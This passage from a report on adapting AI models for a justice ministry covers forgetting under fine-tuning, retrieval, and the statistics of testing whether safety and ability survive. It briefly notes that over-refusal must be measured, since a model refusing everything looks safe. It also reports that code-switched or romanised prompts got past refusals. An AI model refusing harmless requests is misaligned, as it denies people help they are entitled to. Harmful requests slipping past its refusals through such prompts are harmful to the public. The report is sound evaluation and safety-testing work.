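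*RL's Razor* tests this explanation on science questions with four methods. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers prepared in advance, and only one method in each pair learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy while moving less from the original model, so the difference came from the source of the answers rather than from learning from mistakes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting with fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. Its simplified mathematical model suggests that this result holds when a model has several distinct ways of answering, as language models do, but can reverse when it has only one.

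This account does not easily explain why DPO, a preference optimisation method that learns from prepared answers, still preserved general ability well in the legal experiments. DPO probably did so because it uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference during training. SimPO, the method in *RL's Razor* that learned from prepared good and bad answers, has no such copy.

Neither approach replaces the more intensive training stages of national adaptation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model already produces, so it is a poor way to teach a fact the model has never seen, such as a notice period. It also doesn't always preserve the model's values, as the animal compassion experiment showed.

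### Leaving the weights alone

A ministry can avoid forgetting altogether by supplying law and custom in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps its original abilities and faults. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2026) lists retrieval among the ways to make a model more reliable without fully retraining it. When parliament changes the notice period for a tenancy, the ministry replaces one document and the assistant can use the new rule the same day, whereas a model trained on the old rule may keep giving it.

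Banerjee and Mukherjee explain that most retrieval systems look for passages that resemble the question, and so miss answers that depend on connections between documents. The model then makes a plausible guess. Their example is technical support, where an answer may depend on how one version of an operating system works with a particular library. Legal answers often depend on such connections too. One act may set the notice period, another may exempt state-owned flats, and a third may have amended both. Banerjee and Mukherjee propose retrieving from a graph that records how items relate to each other. A ministry could build one from the cross-references in its statutes.

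Retrieval also can't train a model to write good Basque or to refuse harmful requests in it. It works worst for the languages that most need help, because the model splits their text into more tokens, so fewer statutes fit in the prompt and each takes longer to process.

Instructions can give a model local manners and customs, but they change its behaviour while they are in place, sometimes more than training does. Two studies described earlier compared instructions with training directly. In the finished Mistral assistant, a prompt brought out a chosen trait far more than preference optimisation did. In the economics experiments, right-leaning examples in a prompt affected answers about economics but hardly any others. This favours instructions for a ministry that wants local advice on one subject and the original model's views on the rest. However, the experiments with personas showed that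 instructions don't guarantee safety.

Those comparisons concern opinions and traits, not law. A fair test for law would give the original and trained models the same questions, with and without the relevant statutes in the prompt. If the original model, given the statutes, did as well as the trained one, the ministry would have little reason to train on law. The result probably depends on the model. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, legal preference optimisation raised Llama 3.1 8B's LegalBench score by 15.4% but changed the scores of the two largest Qwen models by less than 0.1%.

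## Which tests would show damage, or show that there is none?

A single test can show that adaptation damaged a model, if the adapted model reliably does worse on it than the model it came from. To show that there is no damage, a developer has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then test enough prompts, in enough subjects and languages, to rule out a loss of that size. None of the national projects described so far has published an evaluation like this.

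### Three models under the same conditions

If the justice ministry has fine-tuned an assistant on 20,000 legal questions, it should compare that assistant with the exact version it started from and with a control, which is a second copy of that version trained on an equal amount of general examples. The first comparison shows how much the assistant has changed, and the second helps show whether the legal questions or additional training in general caused the change.

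For example, the original model might comply with 10% of harmful requests, the control with 14% and the legal assistant with 15%. Most of the rise would come from further training of any kind, so adding examples of refusals would help the ministry more than cleaning its legal data. If the control had stayed at 10%, the legal examples would be the likely cause. Thede and colleagues used a similar control and found that legal content had not caused the loss of ability. A ministry that starts from a base model should also test the original developer's finished assistant.

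All the models need to be tested with the same prompts and settings, because a change of settings can affect scores more than the training does. According to the Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*, the project's older method had models answer directly, without the chat format or any written reasoning. This understated one small reasoning model's mathematics and science scores by as much as 30 points. A ministry that copied the original model's score from a technical report and tested its own model differently could find a large gain or loss that the training did not cause.

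Even the hardware has a small effect on a model's answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 25,282 questions several times. Rerunning the identical model changed 1.3% of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. Switching the software or the processors changed as many as 2.8%, although overall accuracy hardly moved.

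Test settings can't always be matched exactly. For instance, users can switch off reasoning in Alibaba's original model but not in the largest Qwen3 Swallow model. In such cases, the ministry could test both with reasoning on, then test each again as the public would use it, with the ministry's system prompt and legal database in place.

The ministry can test a single released model to claim that the model is safe, but to claim that its training method preserves safety, it has to repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose the rate of compliance with harmful requests varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Testing the model from one run on a million prompts would measure that model's rate almost exactly, but leave the method's average rate uncertain by about 6 points either way. Three runs would reduce this uncertainty to about 3.4 points. Few governments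 can afford to repeat a trillion tokens of training, but they could repeat a smaller version to see how much the results vary.

### Ability tests that are still hard enough

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test can still reveal a collapse in ability, but it may miss a moderate loss. For example, a model that has lost some of its ability in university mathematics may still get every school problem right.

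The strongest models now score close to the maximum on several common tests. In August 2025, the Swallow Project found that GPT-5 was approaching the maximum score on all six of its Japanese tests. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, every model in its comparison scored high, and one of OpenAI's small open models beat GPT-5. In May 2026, the project dropped its 100 Japanese mathematics problems because of saturation and replaced them with harder ones from PolyMath. It kept the English counterpart, MATH-500, which is probably close to its ceiling too, because the project had found that the best models did about equally well in both languages.

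A test's usefulness to the ministry depends on how its own starting model scores. A test that is too easy to show a loss in GPT-5 may still show one in a model with 8 billion weights, but no test can show a loss if the starting model already scores no better than chance.

The choice of tests also affects the average. The Swallow team attributed its models' modest averages in 2025 partly to their lack of deep reasoning and partly to the tests, only two of which measured knowledge. Developers should therefore choose the tests before training and publish every score. Swallow's current list has eight tests in Japanese and seven in English, plus MT-Bench, but none that measures refusals, political balance or tool use. CapTrack fills some of these gaps by also measuring what a model does by default and how it carries out a task. τ²-bench tests whether an agent can use tools to help a simulated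 customer while following a company's rules.

### Refusals in every language the public uses

Developers seldom publish the safety results that a ministry would need for comparison. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. Of the 24 models with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

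The survey is from mid-2025, and companies may have done work they did not report. But without a report, a ministry doesn't know how safe the model was in its language before adaptation. Yong and colleagues note that Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, and that developers have since adapted the model to other languages, including Indonesian.

The ministry needs a minimum safety standard as well as a comparison with the original model, because the original may itself be unsafe. Meta's assistant was already unsafe in Basque, so an adapted version that only matched it would still be unfit for public use.

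Test results should also include the model's score in its worst language, which an average can hide. Yong and colleagues reexamined published harmlessness scores for four assistants from 2023. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.6, but its lowest score was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for Google's PaLM 2.

People sometimes switch languages in the middle of a sentence or type Arabic in Latin letters. Yong and colleagues cite studies in which prompts written in each of these ways got past refusals. The ministry could ask native speakers to rewrite some of its test prompts in these ways, including harmless ones. The harmless prompts are needed to detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero.

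### Tests written for local customs and law

Translated requests miss harms that only local people would recognise. In Thailand, for example, a post insisting that festival lanterns don't disturb aircraft could be dangerous. This example comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test in seven Southeast Asian languages with an English version of every prompt. It includes translated general prompts, safe and harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics, and requests for material encouraging people to break local taboos. Four people labelled each item about taboos, and items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive". They disagreed, for example, about criticism of Thailand's royal family.

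The study also tests finished regional models directly, comparing three SEA-LION models with the originals they were adapted from. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe before and after adaptation.

| Adapted model | Original | General, English | General, regional languages | Taboos, regional languages | Native speakers' prompts, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION v3 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 95.9 → 94.1 | 91.8 → 90.1 | 76.4 → 83.8 | 72.1 → 81.3 |
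| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 → 96.3 | 83.6 → 94.2 | 83.0 → 90.8 | 70.9 → 80.9 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION v4 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 94.8 → 95.3 | 95.2 → 94.3 | 88.8 → 87.4 | 84.7 → 83.8 |

The two v3 models became clearly safer on local subjects and the v4 model changed little, so adaptation evidently doesn't have to make a model less safe. We can't tell whether the safer models just refused more, because the paper's response rates are identical in every column for several different models, which looks like a copying error. Some of the paper's authors work at AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION. The comparison leaves out the smaller Llama version discussed earlier, so that model's refusals remain untested.

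The automatic graders are another weakness. Tasawong and colleagues tested a range of models that classify text as safe or harmful, and their scores for classifying answers were about 21 points lower on the set about taboos than on the general set. Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of harmful answers to harmless prompts. A ministry would badly need to catch those answers, because most citizens ask harmless questions. Native speakers should therefore read a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

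Other regions have similar tests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists IndoSafety for Indonesia, Qorgau for Kazakh and Russian, and IndicSafe for languages of South Asia, among others.

For law, *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match. It has 2,342 questions based on customs and laws in 50 countries, and about half of the questions are on law. If a user's plan breaks a local rule, the model should point this out. If the user names no country, the model should cover the places where the plan would cause trouble. If the plan breaks no rule, the model should help without a needless warning. The model should also refuse some requests to compare countries' laws or customs. A ministry might reasonably reject this last requirement, since law students make such comparisons all the time.

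The scoring suits the problem of omissions. A second model lists the rules that an answer mentions, and two scores compare them with the expected rules:

faithfulness = expected rules mentioned / all rules mentioned

coverage = expected rules mentioned / all expected rules

Suppose the answer to a question about eviction is expected to mention three rules. If it mentions four rules, including two of the expected three, its faithfulness is 50% (two of four) and its coverage is 67% (two of three). An assistant that stopped mentioning the right of appeal would score lower on coverage even if everything it said was true.

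SafeWorld can't replace a national test, though. It averages only about 23 legal questions per country, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original list of rules, which other models and people then checked. The ministry's lawyers could write a larger set with the same structure and update it when the law changes.

Changing the format of a test can reverse which questions draw more harmful answers. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, tested models with provocative questions about 11 cultures. Their global set repeats the same 74 questions for every culture, and their local set has 348 questions about sensitivities particular to one culture. When the researchers asked each question directly, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 17.7% of the global set and 72.0% of the local set. When they led up to each question through a conversation of five to eight turns,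 the rates were 31.7% for the global set and 19.7% for the local set.

They then used ORPO, another preference optimisation method, to train Mistral to prefer culturally sensitive answers. This cut the rate for direct questions to 3.1% on the global set and 2.4% on the local set. The paper's headline figure, a fall from 72.0% to 3.1%, compares a starting rate from the local set with a final rate from the global set. This mismatch doesn't exaggerate the improvement here, but in another study it could make a loss look like a gain. The local set is also too small to judge single cultures. Nearly all the percentages for Russian are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests 11 questions, so one changed answer would move the score by about nine points.

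### Knowing a custom and respecting it

A test of cultural knowledge can't replace a test of behaviour. *AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries. For each one, a language model wrote roughly five multiple-choice questions about the custom and five requests that disparage it, and people checked them. One request is for an argument that Chinese people should give up their concern with "face" in favour of Western directness. Two language models scored each answer for respect, whereas two other tests of the kind described above label answers safe or harmful.

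| Model | Knowledge | Respect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6 | 55.6 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7 | 54.2 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1 | 59.9 | 0.02 |

The correlation between knowledge and respect across customs is close to zero, so a model that knew more about a custom was no more respectful of it. The correlation is low partly because most knowledge scores were near the maximum and varied little. Kang and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by putting false information about the customs into the prompts. Knowledge scores fell sharply, but respect did not.

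They also used DPO to train Llama on knowledgeable, respectful answers about Chinese customs. Its respect score rose by 12.6 points for China and by 14.7 for both Japan and South Korea, so the model probably learned to be more respectful in general. That may be useful, but a higher respect score doesn't prove that a model understands a particular country.

A higher score also isn't always better, because the graders marked down answers that might offend local people, which could penalise fair criticism of a custom that harms women. The set has no versions in the countries' own languages, and none of the models was a national one. It still gives a good reason to look beyond quizzes. For example, the Swallow models' gains in knowledge of Japan don't show how those models treat Japanese customs.

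### A full set of tests

No single test of political even-handedness suits every country, because parties and disputes differ. The ministry could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the side they take, such as one asking for the best case for a border claim and one asking for the best case against it, and compare the evidence and caveats in the answers. A voting-advice questionnaire like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat would add an outside standard.

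| What to measure | Suitable test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and mathematics | GPQA and the harder PolyMath problems | Everyday and legal reasoning |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | Work on large existing programs |
| Agents and tool use | τ²-bench | Government databases and the national language |
| Following instructions | IFBench, with a local version such as M-IFEval-Ja | Whether the content is right |
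| Other languages | MMLU-ProX, the same exam questions in many languages | Quality of writing and most minority languages |
| Harmful compliance | Multilingual SORRY-Bench | Long conversations and purely local harms |
| Over-refusal | XSTest or OR-Bench, translated | Harmless questions that sound alarming only locally |
| Mixed-language text | Native speakers' rewrites of the two sets above | Comparison with other projects |
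| Political even-handedness | Matched prompts, or FairPoliticsQA for Japan | Disputes its authors did not think of |
| Local culture | SEA-SafeguardBench or AdaCultureSafe | Much of the disagreement within a country |
| Local law | The latest bar exam and questions like SafeWorld's | Recent amendments |

Most of these tests are public, so some of their questions may be in the new training text. The ministry should write some prompts of its own and keep them private.

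### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the original complies with 44 of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests, or 10%, and the adapted model complies with 66, or 15%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% interval for the rise is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 440 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 440) = 0.05 ± 0.044,

or about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The test is evidence of damage, but the true rise could be negligible or could nearly double the rate.

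Now suppose the adapted model complies with 53 requests, or 12%. The interval for the change runs from −2.1 to 6.1 points. It includes zero, so a developer could report "no significant difference", but it also includes a rise of six points. If the true rate had risen from 10% to 12%, a test of this size would fail to detect it about five times in six. With only 20 prompts, a developer would hardly ever find a significant difference, even if the training was careless.

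A claim of preservation has to reverse the burden of proof. The ministry first chooses the largest rise it would accept, say 2 points, and claims preservation only if the results rule out a bigger one. If both true rates are 10%, the number of prompts it needs for each model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 2,800.

The value 1.645 means that a model whose true rate has risen by 2 points has at most a 5% chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. Reducing the acceptable rise to 1 point would take about 11,000 prompts.

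Pairing can reduce these numbers. Both models answer the same requests, so the ministry can compare them request by request. In the example with a rise from 10% to 15%, the answers might look like this:

| | Original refused | Original complied |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model refused | 366 | 8 |
| Adapted model complied | 30 | 36 |

Only the 38 requests on which the models differ are evidence about the change. If adaptation had no overall effect, they should split about evenly, and a split of at least 30 to 8 towards compliance would happen by chance about once in 4,200 tries. The interval for the rise in compliance narrows to between 2.3 and 7.7 points.

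The number of prompts needed to rule out a 2-point rise now depends on f, the share of requests on which the two models differ:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / 0.02².

If the two models differ on 5% of requests, about 770 prompts are enough. If they differ on 18%, as two unrelated models with 10% rates would, the ministry needs 2,800, as many as without pairing. Pairing therefore helps most after light adaptation.

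Kübler and colleagues used paired tests on compressed models, which store or process numbers less precisely to save computing. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B show why it matters whether the changed answers are better or worse. One version differed from the original on 9.0% of questions and had clearly lost accuracy, by 0.79 points. The other differed on 8.7% but showed no overall loss. Kübler and colleagues also caution that a model that barely passes may still have a small loss, since their method is meant to detect damage and doesn't prove that there is none.

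Related prompts carry less information than their number suggests. SORRY-Bench has ten requests on each topic, and a model that starts to help with one kind of fraud may help with others. If the correlation within a topic is ρ, the effective number of prompts is

440 / (1 + 9ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, the 440 requests provide about as much evidence as 230 independent ones. Translating them into eight languages shows where refusals fail, but it doesn't provide eight times as much evidence.

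Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an unchanged model would fail at least one about 64% of the time. It also makes preservation harder to prove, because the model has to pass every test. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 6,000 unpaired prompts per test, or 1,700 paired ones if the models differ on 5% of them.

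To keep the work manageable, the ministry could set strict limits for a few results, such as refusals in the national language and legal rights that answers must mention, and publish intervals for the rest. The limits should depend on the harm. A rise of 2 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers means 20 more for every 1,000 harmful requests, which might be tolerable for insults but not for instructions on making weapons.
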